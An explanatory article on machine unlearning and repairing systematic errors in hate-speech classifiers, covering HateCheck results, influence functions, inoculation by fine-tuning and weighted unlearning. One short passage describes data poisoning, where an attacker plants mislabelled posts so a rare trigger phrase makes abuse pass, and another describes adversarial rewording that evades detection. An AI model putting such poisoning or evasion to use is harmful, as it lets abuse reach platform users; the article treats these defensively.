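# Machine unlearning of specific failures in text classifiers

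## Hate-speech classifiers and their systematic errors

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and social media platforms use them to catch hate speech, which *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one. Developers normally judge a classifier by how often it is right on posts held back from training. A classifier can score well on this test and still repeatedly mislabel one kind of post, such as familiar abuse in altered spelling or harmless sentences that mention Muslims. Developers who find such a fault can train the model further on corrected examples. A second approach, developed since the mid-2010s, is machine unlearning, which covers methods for removing a chosen behaviour or the influence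 of chosen data from a trained model.

### From text to verdict

The usual design begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Software cuts the post into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A common word is a single token, but a misspelt word is usually split into several. Each token becomes a list of numbers (768 of them in the basic version of BERT). Twelve layers then revise each list using the others, so the word "not" can change the numbers for the verb that follows it. The final output is a single list, h, that represents the whole post.

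A final layer converts h into a score. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, z = w·h + b, then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The operator picks a threshold t, and the system marks a post as hateful when p is at least t.

Google had already trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of English text, so its weights hold a good deal of information about English but nothing in particular about a moderation policy. Developers add that by fine-tuning. They attach the final layer, run labelled posts through the network and adjust all the weights, including the encoder's, to reduce the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability that a post is hateful and y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for any other. The loss is large for confident mistakes, but it depends only on the prediction and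 the label, not on how the classifier reached the prediction. If nearly every training post that mentions a certain group is hateful, fine-tuning can easily reduce the loss by raising the score whenever the group's name occurs.

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on 24,783 tweets and another on 99,996. Only 5.8% of the tweets in the first set and 5.0% in the second were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% or 95% of the time. They therefore gave hateful tweets extra weight in the loss and reported macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the hateful label combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for both labels. The two models scored 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100.

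Suppose a platform uses a threshold of 0.5 and removes a post that makes HATEFUL CLAIM about GROUP, which scores 0.93. The author rewords the post so that any human reader would understand the same thing, but the new version scores 0.31 and stays up. The sum z drops from about 2.6 to about −0.8. The new version is an adversarial phrasing, a rewording that keeps a text's meaning but changes the classifier's verdict to a wrong one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but would also catch every harmless post that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

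Badly placed thresholds cause many errors on their own. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with some five million queries during 2024, including Perspective, a free scoring service from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Yet its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 82.9%. Perspective ranked the posts much better than it classified them, and a lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful posts it missed. A developer with this kind of fault should adjust the threshold before considering retraining or unlearning.

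Platforms are now giving much of this work to large language models, which receive the moderation policy as written instructions and need no fine-tuning by the platform. These models can still be used with a score and a threshold. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, outputs a probability that a text breaks the stated policy, and in *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) converted that probability into a verdict using a threshold of 0.5.

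### Failure modes and other kinds of error

A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which a classifier errs systematically. A kind of input is describable if a person can tell whether a post belongs to it without running the classifier, which rules out "whatever the classifier gets wrong". The errors are systematic if the error rate on that kind of input is well above the rate on other inputs and stays there on fresh examples.

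Averages hide such regions because the regions are small. In an invented example, posts with altered spelling make up 1% of traffic, and a classifier gets 60% of them wrong, against 4% of all other posts. Its overall error is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.04, or about 4.6%. Lowering the error rate on the altered posts to 4% would raise overall accuracy from 95.4% to 96.0%. That gain could easily be mistaken for noise, and it would disappear if the repair also raised the error rate on other posts by 0.6 percentage points.

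Poor overall accuracy differs from systematic error in that the mistakes are spread over most kinds of post, and the developer needs a better model or a better threshold more than a targeted repair. Random errors are also spread out, falling on borderline posts that a second copy of the same model, trained from a different starting point, might well classify correctly.

Comparing several classifiers helps to distinguish systematic errors from chance ones. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck's test posts in September 2026. All four models disagreed with HateCheck's labels on 26 posts, far more than the roughly 2.7 expected by chance if their errors were independent within each type of test. But 24 of the 26 contained abuse of individuals, or of targets outside any protected group, which HateCheck labels as non-hateful and the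 models labelled as hateful. On these posts, the models departed from HateCheck's definition of hate speech. A platform whose rules forbid personal abuse would have no reason to correct them, so developers have to decide what the right labels are before they can call such a pattern a failure mode.

Hate-speech classifiers miss some abuse and flag some harmless speech. Altered spelling can hide abuse because a changed word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, which may no longer raise the score. Negation can cause either error. "No GROUP deserves to die" is harmless but shares most of its words with a threat, while a negated compliment may be an insult that the classifier misses. Classifiers may also flag posts that quote an insult in order to condemn it, because those posts still contain the insult. Finally, they may wrongly treat identity terms, words that name a social group, as a sign of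 hate and flag harmless posts that contain them.

Some errors are planted deliberately. An attacker can add mislabelled posts to the training data so that the classifier learns to associate a rare trigger phrase with the label "harmless". Posts containing that phrase may then pass regardless of what else they say. Testing the classifier on ordinary users' posts is unlikely to reveal the phrase.

### HateCheck

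HateCheck, which appeared in conference proceedings in August 2021, was designed to find such regions. Röttger and colleagues borrowed the functional test from software engineering, where it means a set of inputs that checks one specified behaviour. They drew 59 candidate tests from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of 16 British, German and American NGOs. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to call it out, and the team wrote tests for that. They kept 29 tests in 11 classes, 18 for hateful posts and 11 for non-hateful ones. They left out anything that required context beyond a single English text, and anything on which people disagreed about the right label, such as humour.

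Each non-hateful post contrasts with a hateful one and differs from it as little as possible, so a classifier that relies on single words will get one of the two wrong. Most posts come from templates with a slot for a slur or for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 posts, and the team wrote another 406 individually. Five of ten trained annotators then checked each post. For 22 posts, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed these and all others from the same templates, 173 posts in total. Of the 3,728 that remained, 2,563 are hateful.

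They ran four classifiers on the suite: the two fine-tuned BERT models, Perspective (its "identity attack" score, with a 50% cutoff) and SiftNinja, a commercial filter from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier labeled correctly on selected tests.

| Kind of post | Correct label | BERT, smaller dataset | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
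| Explicit dehumanisation | hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Hate with spaces added inside words | hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Hate with characters replaced | hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Hate as a negated positive statement | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hateful statement | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
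| Neutral mention of a group | non-hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Swearing without hate | non-hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All 3,728 posts | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Both BERT models and Perspective handled plain dehumanisation and harmless swearing, but performed very poorly when a word or two reversed the meaning of a hostile phrase. Perspective, the best of the four overall, classified only 3.8% of the negated hateful statements correctly. It also flagged almost every post that expressed hate by negating a positive statement, so most likely hostile-sounding words near a group's name were enough for a high score, regardless of the surrounding words. SiftNinja had poor overall accuracy and caught 9.0% of the hateful posts. Its 96.2% on negated hateful statements reflects little more than how rarely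 it flagged anything, which shows why a result on one test means little without the result on the contrasting test.

A model can fail on only part of a test. The BERT model trained on the smaller dataset correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of one slur but none of the reclaimed uses of three others. On posts from the group templates, it was right 34.9% of the time when the group was women and 69 to 74% of the time for the other six groups. The second BERT model was least accurate when the group was disabled people, at 37.1%. Since the two models share an architecture, the difference suggests that their training data is the cause. However, HateCheck only compares inputs with outputs, so it cannot show which tweets were responsible. A high score on it also does not establish general competence, because the posts are synthetic, clean and on average under nine words long. Röttger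 and colleagues present the suite as a complement to tests on real posts.

### Where detectors stand in 2026

Since 2021, altered spelling and negation have become much smaller problems on these tests. At least some current systems still misclassify speech that condemns hate or reclaims slurs, and at least some still protect certain groups better than others.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models with instructions but no worked examples, and they did not improve on every kind of error. Llama-3 misclassified 5.9% of posts with replaced characters and 8.0% of neutral mentions of a group, but 93.75% of condemnations that quote hate. Mistral and Flan-T5 misclassified 76.6% and 84.8% of those condemnations, so all three did worse on them than either BERT model.

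*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested three small models of two to three billion parameters in 36 combinations of model, definition and prompt. On average they wrongly flagged 32.4% of the non-hateful posts and missed only 4.1% of the hateful ones. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on negated hateful statements, compared with BERT's 12.8%, but only 38.5% on condemnations that quote hate. None of the spelling tests was among the ten weakest, so accuracy on each was at least 88.6%. The best combination reached a macro F1 of 94.3 because its prompts contained the most similar labelled posts from HateCheck. As Bateni warns, those can be near-duplicates of the post being classified, so the figure probably overstates the model's performance.

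Wang and Song report the highest scores. The four models they tested, all from Chinese providers, achieved a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on hateful and on non-hateful posts) between 0.953 and 0.966. Even posts that condemn hate speech had become manageable, with MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the model they single out for this error, misjudging 27 of 173. Hate against women was still missed more often than hate against other groups. Across 325 hateful templates in which only the named group changed, Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. When the sentence concerned women, the models' explanations tended to recast it as personal dislike, though such explanations may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts.

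To close the gap for women, Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap shrank to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition lists national origin but not immigration. Any evaluation of a repair, whether to the prompt or to the weights, has to account for such side effects.

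The best HateCheck scores may be somewhat inflated. The suite has been public for years, and Bateni passes on a suggestion that Llama-3 may have seen it during training. Results on other material are also worse. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. None of the systems reliably matched the community's judgement on whether a use was reclaimed, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Supplying definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Several of those models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

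Evidence is patchier outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added 13,579 validated posts in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. In its tests, current models did worst on slang and also did poorly on implicit hate and counter-speech. It is unclear in which language they did worst, since the paper lists Tagalog in its abstract and Vietnamese in its introduction.

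Perspective will soon drop out of these comparisons because its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its users will have to move to other systems. A platform that rents a language model through an API generally has neither the model's weights nor its training data, and most of the repairs that researchers have proposed require at least one of these.

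### The origin of machine unlearning

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, published by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang in 2015, introduced the term "machine unlearning" and proposed a way to remove particular data from a system without retraining it from scratch. The method rewrites learning algorithms so that the model depends on its training data only through a small number of sums. Forgetting an example then means subtracting its share from those sums and updating the model. Data-protection law soon made the problem commercially important. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a trained model may retain traces of records that its owner has deleted. Cao and Yang also had polluted training data in mind, and researchers have since extended unlearning to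 bias, dangerous knowledge and other unwanted behaviour. Correcting behaviour is harder from the outset, because a person who asks for erasure can usually say whose records should go, whereas a developer whose classifier flags condemnations of hate must first work out which training examples, if any, caused the error.

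## Finding where a failure comes from

Most failures have one of three causes. The training data may contain bad examples, it may lack examples the classifier needed, or it may be sound but still teach the classifier to rely on a cue that is sometimes misleading. Only in the first case does the developer have something obvious to make the classifier forget.

Bad examples include posts with wrong labels, posts that an attacker planted, and skewed samples, in which every label is right but the collection as a whole is misleading. For example, a team that gathers posts about a group by searching for slurs will end up with very few harmless posts that mention the group. Examples are missing when, for instance, nobody in the training set writes a slur with a digit in place of a letter. The third origin is harder to spot. Slurs do occur mostly in hateful posts, so a classifier that raises the score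 for a slur is usually right, but it fails on people who quote the slur to condemn it.

Accuracy on fresh data helps to tell a skewed training sample from a sound one. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of each. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. A small neural network learned the colours and classified only 38.6% of the test images correctly. The other example is Adult, a table of 1994 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex and income are correlated in both its training and test data, and an ordinary network reached 85.4% accuracy, higher than any of the eight versions adjusted to ignore sex. Removing a false cue should therefore raise accuracy on fresh, representative posts, while removing a cue that holds in the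 real world will usually lower it.

### Why rewording may leave nothing to forget

These distinctions give a reason not to use unlearning on adversarial phrasings. Unlearning removes the influence of training examples, but a classifier that misses a reworded threat has often seen no threats worded that way, or has learned from thousands of correctly labelled posts to rely on a few telltale words. In the first case there is no influence to remove. In the second, the influence comes from too many posts for a small forget set (the examples a developer gives to an unlearning method) to fix the weakness.

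The first premise is true of unlearning in its original sense, but researchers now use the word more loosely. The fastest version of Chen and colleagues' method adjusts the model using new pairs of examples that differ only in the attribute the model should ignore. It deletes no training examples and is close to training on counterexamples. Such a method could help with rewording, but the improvement would come from the new pairs.

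The second premise is an empirical claim with exceptions. An attacker's trigger phrase is a kind of rewording, and the posts planted in the training data to make it work are an obvious forget set. Annotators who don't recognise coded abuse may label it harmless, and the classifier then learns from those mislabelled examples to miss it. HateCheck can't show which explanation applies, so a developer has to test each failure mode separately.

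However, removing examples that teach a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several relevant experiments on grammar. In one, Misra and Mahowald deleted every phrase of the type "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the resulting language model still learned the construction from related ones. In another, Oba and colleagues taught models invented words and found that the models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Language models can apparently learn some patterns from indirect evidence and not others, so the size of the forget set is only part of the problem.

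### Retraining without the suspects

The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, train again and see whether the failure persists. Sindlinger and colleagues used a version of this test on small language models. They split the training text into sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences without it. They trained one model on all the sentences and another, from the same starting weights, on only those without the property. They attributed a behaviour to the removed sentences only if the first model preferred the correct test sentence to every incorrect alternative and the second did not.

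For a hate-speech classifier, the corresponding measure is the error rate on new examples of the failure. For example, a developer might suspect that 400 mislabelled posts cause a classifier to flag 60% of posts condemning hate speech. She would remove them and retrain with five random seeds, then repeat the process with 400 randomly chosen posts removed instead. If the rate falls to 25% without the suspected posts but stays near 60% after the random removals, the suspected posts caused much of the failure. The random removals are needed for comparison because retraining alone can shift the rate by a few percentage points.

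A classifier's accuracy on the removed posts is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) retrained ResNet-18, an image classifier, without 5,000 randomly chosen photographs. The retrained models classified 94.75% of the missing photographs correctly, about the same as the 94.35% for test images, because the remaining data contained plenty of similar pictures.

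If a failure persists after retraining without the suspected posts, those posts may still have contributed to it, since other posts may cause the same error. If the failure disappears but clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test data) falls sharply, the suspected posts probably helped the classifier learn a cue it needed.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

To retrain a model without suspect training examples, a developer first needs to identify some. A developer who has none can instead test whether training on a few new examples is enough to fix the problem. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, designed this test for challenge sets, which are collections of examples altered to make models fail. They took a model trained on ordinary data, trained it further on a small number of challenge examples, and stopped when its performance on ordinary development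 data had not improved for five passes. They then measured its performance on held-out ordinary and challenge examples.

They distinguished three outcomes:

- The model improves on the challenge set and keeps its original performance. The original data probably lacked variety.
- Neither result changes. The model itself is probably unable to handle the challenge.
- Performance on the original data falls, whether or not the challenge results improve. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains a misleading regularity that the other lacks.

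Five of their six challenge sets tested natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tested reading comprehension. The table gives results for two neural networks that predate BERT: ESIM for inference and BiDAF for reading comprehension.

| Challenge set | Alteration | Result of fine-tuning |
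|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap; original accuracy stayed high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap; original accuracy stayed high |
| Spelling errors | a misspelt word | little change on either test |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | little change on either test |
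| Numerical reasoning | new sentence pairs about quantities | 100 examples closed the whole gap; original accuracy fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a distracting sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap; original performance fell by 7% |

One hundred examples amounted to less than 0.03% of the original training set, so the failures on word overlap and negation look like gaps in the data. This supports the idea that weakness to rewording often reflects missing coverage. The spelling result suggests a different cause. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that reads individual characters, and it did no better. For these models, neither forgetting nor a modest number of new examples was likely to help. The small language models that Bateni tested handled altered spelling fairly well without fine-tuning for the task, so a developer with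 this failure may do best to switch to a different model.

A quick recovery can be misleading. Every altered sentence in the negation set contains the same meaningless phrase, so a model can pass by learning to ignore that phrase, without understanding "not" any better. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" correctly classified 82% of the examples in the numerical set, so fine-tuning had probably taught the model those rules and no arithmetic. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the same problem in reading comprehension, where models may have overfitted to quirks of the challenge set.

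Larger pretrained models can also show the third outcome. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 100 to 300 altered examples from a table-reasoning task. Performance improved on the altered test sets but declined on the original ones.

The test also needs a reasonable balance of labels. If every challenge example has the same label, the model can succeed by always predicting that label, and Liu and colleagues left out one challenge set for this reason. HateCheck would pose the same problem because all the posts in a functional test share a label. A developer who inoculates a classifier with negated hateful statements, which are all harmless, should also include the contrasting hateful posts and test on wordings from different templates.

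Inoculation alone doesn't identify the origin of a failure, because new examples can either fill a gap in the training data or outweigh bad examples already there. Comparing it with retraining without the suspect examples is more informative. If that retraining fixes the failure and leaves clean accuracy intact, unlearning is a sensible option. If only inoculation works, the more likely problem is a gap in the training data, and the developer should add examples. If neither works, the model probably can't represent the distinction.

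### Influence functions

A developer with 100,000 training posts can't retrain the model once for each post. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example were removed or reweighted. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss on n training examples, and ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂) the loss on example zⱼ. Giving zⱼ a small extra weight ε moves the best weights to approximately θ̂ − εH⁻¹∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂). Removing it from an average over n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so

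θ̂₋ⱼ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂).

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss on zⱼ rises fastest. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the weights move least in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

To score an example's effect on robustness, one combines this change with the loss on a set of altered test examples z̃:

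R(zⱼ) = Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂).

Dividing R by n gives the estimated change in total loss on the altered examples if zⱼ were removed. A negative score means removing zⱼ should make the model more robust. Using ordinary test examples in the same formula estimates the effect on general performance.

In an invented example, ten training posts contain the same slur. Eight are hateful, and two quote the slur to condemn it. The classifier has a single weight, w, which it applies when the slur is present, so the predicted probability that such a post is hateful is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Training sets p to 0.8, the share of hateful posts, which makes w about 1.386. The gradient is p − y, or −0.2 for each hateful post (y = 1) and 0.8 for each harmless one (y = 0), and H is p(1 − p) = 0.16.

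Removing one hateful post should change w by (1/10) × (−0.2/0.16) = −0.125, which is close to the change of −0.134 from retraining on the other nine. For a new post that quotes the slur in condemnation, R is 0.8 × (−0.2)/0.16 = −1.0, so its loss should change by −0.10. The true change is −0.105. The estimate is much less accurate for the two harmless posts, which are more influential. Removing one of them should raise w by 0.5, but the true increase is 0.693.

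The eight hateful posts all have the same score, so none of them contributes more to the failure than the others. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier keeps flagging condemnations until the developer removes seven of the eight, and by then it misses every hateful post that contains the slur. Trying to make a classifier forget a cue that good data supports has this effect.

Suppose the classifier also has a second weight, v, for an altered spelling of the slur, with a slight penalty that keeps v at zero unless the training data move it. No training post contains the altered spelling, so the gradient for v is zero on every training post. A hateful post with that spelling scores 0.5 whichever training posts the developer removes, so R is zero for all ten. Training on one correctly labelled example of the new spelling would raise v. BERT uses the same weights for all kinds of text, so influence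 is rarely exactly zero in practice, but removing old posts is still an indirect way to teach a new spelling.

The formula also explains why removing one example can be similar to adding another. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two have approximately the same effect if the examples' gradients are opposite. A developer could therefore describe the same adjustment as forgetting one post or learning from a new one.

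### From deleting examples to reweighting them

Chen and colleagues were early users of influence functions to find and repair a bias. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when only a protected attribute changed, ranked the training examples by their influence on that difference, and adjusted the weights to remove the effect of the examples that contributed most. In a logistic regression that distinguished coloured 3s from coloured 8s, unlearning just 50 examples raised accuracy from 65% to about 91%. A version that used external pairs of examples differing only in the protected attribute raised a deeper network's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 38.6% to 71.7% in about a minute. On Adult, it cut the measured gender bias from 0.0195 to 0.0005, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.9%. BERT's preference for gender stereotypes fell from 60.3% to 57.8% (50% is ideal), while its preference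 for racial ones stayed at about 57%. Small interventions worked very well on an artificial skew, but this is little evidence that they would fix weaknesses that come from correct or missing data.

In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the argument about rewording. Their method gives every training example its own weight, so it doesn't need a small forget set. They developed it to prevent over-unlearning, the damage to useful behaviour caused by forgetting more than intended.

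They first trained a linear model on the Adult dataset, then retrained it with each training example removed in turn. For each removal they recorded the changes in fairness (the gap between the predictions for men and women), robustness (the loss on altered test examples) and utility (the loss on ordinary ones). The rank correlation with utility was −0.11 for fairness and −0.16 for robustness. Both are close to zero, so removing an example that hurts fairness or robustness is about as likely to reduce utility as to improve it.

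Qiao and colleagues identify three causes of over-unlearning. The first is this lack of correlation. The second is that deletion treats a borderline example the same as a very harmful one, which can overshoot and create the opposite bias. The third is that most of the harmful examples stay in the data. About half of the training examples made the model less fair and about three quarters made it less robust, but the usual approach deletes at most 20%.

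That last figure supports the argument that Qiao and colleagues might seem to rebut. If three quarters of the examples contribute to a weakness, it doesn't come from a few bad records, and no small forget set contains its cause. Qiao and colleagues instead dispute the assumptions that a forget set has to be small and that an example must be either kept or deleted.

Their method assigns each example zᵢ a weight change εᵢ, where −1 deletes the example, 0 leaves it alone and a positive value increases its importance. Let mᵢ be the estimated effect of deleting zᵢ on the target measure (unfairness or loss on altered examples) and uᵢ the estimated effect on ordinary loss. Negative values are improvements in both cases. The method then chooses the weights that

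minimise −Σ εᵢmᵢ + λ Σ εᵢ²,

subject to Σ εᵢmᵢ ≤ Δ and Σ εᵢuᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term rewards improvement on the target. The second term keeps the changes small enough for the estimates to remain usable, and λ sets its strength. The first constraint prevents overcorrection, since Δ is the size of the original problem. The second constraint keeps the estimated loss on ordinary data from rising.

The problem has an exact solution. When neither constraint affects it, the solution is εᵢ = mᵢ/(2λ), so the most harmful examples lose the most weight. If that solution would raise the ordinary loss, the method subtracts the part that conflicts with utility. It then updates the model with either a single step of −(1/n) Σ εᵢH⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) or a series of ordinary training steps that use the same weights.

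Qiao and colleagues applied the weights to nine unlearning algorithms, using logistic regression and a small neural network on four datasets: Adult, bank records, photographs of faces and Jigsaw's toxic comments. They also tested larger image models. Weighting gave better fairness or robustness than deletion in every comparison they plotted, and it usually reduced accuracy less. Some weighted models outperformed the original on both the target measure and ordinary performance, most often on the smaller datasets. On larger ones, errors in the influence estimates added up and could slightly reduce utility. Calculating the weights added less than 0.03% to the running time.

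The toxicity experiment used 30,000 comments, 18,000 of them for training, and measured fairness between comments associated with Black people and all others. The paper presents the results as scatter plots, which suggest that the approach can work on text, although only for simple classifiers.

The robustness results are less relevant to rewording than they seem, because Qiao and colleagues altered the list of numbers that represents each test example, not the wording of the comment. They used a formula designed for linear models to move each list straight across the boundary between the two labels. The resulting list may not correspond to any sentence, let alone one with the same meaning. They also built the altered examples against the original model, so the repaired model's improvement on them doesn't show that it would withstand new examples built against it.

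Weighting also can't make up for examples that the training set lacks. In the invented case above, the ten posts have no influence on the altered spelling, so no set of weights on them will change its score. With neural networks, the method recalculates only the last layer. If an encoder gives an altered slur much the same representation as a random typing error, recalculating that layer can't separate them. The method is better suited to skewed data and to cues that a classifier uses too heavily, where the training set already contains counterexamples that need more weight.

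### How reliable the estimates are

Qiao and colleagues checked their influence estimates by removing examples and retraining, and found correlations close to 1. But they tested logistic regression and the last layer of a small network, where the mathematics is most favourable. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that an influence function approximates retraining when the loss is strictly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction. The loss of a full neural network doesn't have this shape. For such a network, the estimate describes how the trained model would respond to extra weight on an example, which may differ from the result of training without that example.

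Retraining without a single example is an unreliable standard. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the result can depend heavily on random variation between runs and may miss effects that appear only when a group of examples is removed. They tested influence estimates on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical construction or fact in question, and the proportion that did varied with the task, model size and method. A developer who reads the top-ranked posts may therefore not find an obvious cause of the failure.

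Better approximations won't remove every disagreement. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on photographs of clothing, where they could calculate influence very accurately. The ranking of the training examples still changed when they measured a raw score instead of the loss, or increased an example's weight instead of deleting it. The ranking from a single training step had almost nothing in common with the one from the inverse-Hessian formula. They recommend choosing a measure that matches the behaviour under investigation, which helped them find mislabelled examples.

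Simpler methods may work as well for text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which plain similarity between examples matched influence functions on text classification. It also notes that BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. A developer should at least check whether a search for similar posts finds the same suspect examples.

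Evidence is mixed on whether changing the training data according to an influence ranking has the predicted effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the real effects of filtering or reweighting data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on harmful advice, selecting the training examples by influence raised or lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour as predicted. However, the most influential examples differed from model to model, so those identified for one classifier may not be the most influential for its replacement.

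Wu and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of influence calculations. They used them to make small changes to some training images, with the aim of making a model forget 5,000 others. The method failed with all three random seeds. With the first seed, even its best version ended up further from the retrained model than two established unlearning methods did. The experiment covered only images and randomly chosen deletions, so it doesn't rule out success with a coherent group of bad posts.

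Influence scores are more useful for identifying training posts that may have caused a failure than for confirming that they did. To check, a developer can remove the highest-ranked posts, retrain the classifier a few times and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random posts. This is usually practical for a classifier the size of BERT.

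## Deleting examples versus removing a behaviour

A search for the cause of a failure rarely finds every training post responsible. A developer who has found some of them may want to remove the influence of those particular posts from the model, or to remove the behaviour the model learned from them. Researchers call both goals "unlearning". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared name leads people to use a method built for one goal and expect it to achieve the other.

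Under one proposal, "untraining" means removing the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, while "unlearning" means removing the influence of every training example of a behaviour or concept, when the forget set may contain only some of them. Since "unlearning" also names the whole field, "behaviour unlearning" is a clearer term for this wider goal.

The two terms mirror an older distinction between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces its errors on the whole population those examples came from. Training usually leads to learning, but a model can fit its training posts and still do badly on new ones. Likewise, a model can lose the influence of 60 posts and still treat similar posts as before.

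### What untraining has to match

Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training algorithm. The original model is then A(D), and the reference model, retrained from scratch on everything except S, is A(D∖S). An unlearning algorithm U starts from the original model and is meant to produce the same result as retraining with less computation.

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so A and U can each produce many slightly different models. The usual definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, therefore compares probabilities. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

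Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ.

Any property must be about as likely in an unlearned model as in one retrained without S. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the probabilities must be identical, which only exact retraining or an equivalent procedure can guarantee.

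As a hypothetical example, let R be the set of models that flag a certain post, and suppose 80% of retrained models flag it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearned models must flag the post in between about 77% and 83% of runs. These limits apply even if flagging the post is a mistake.

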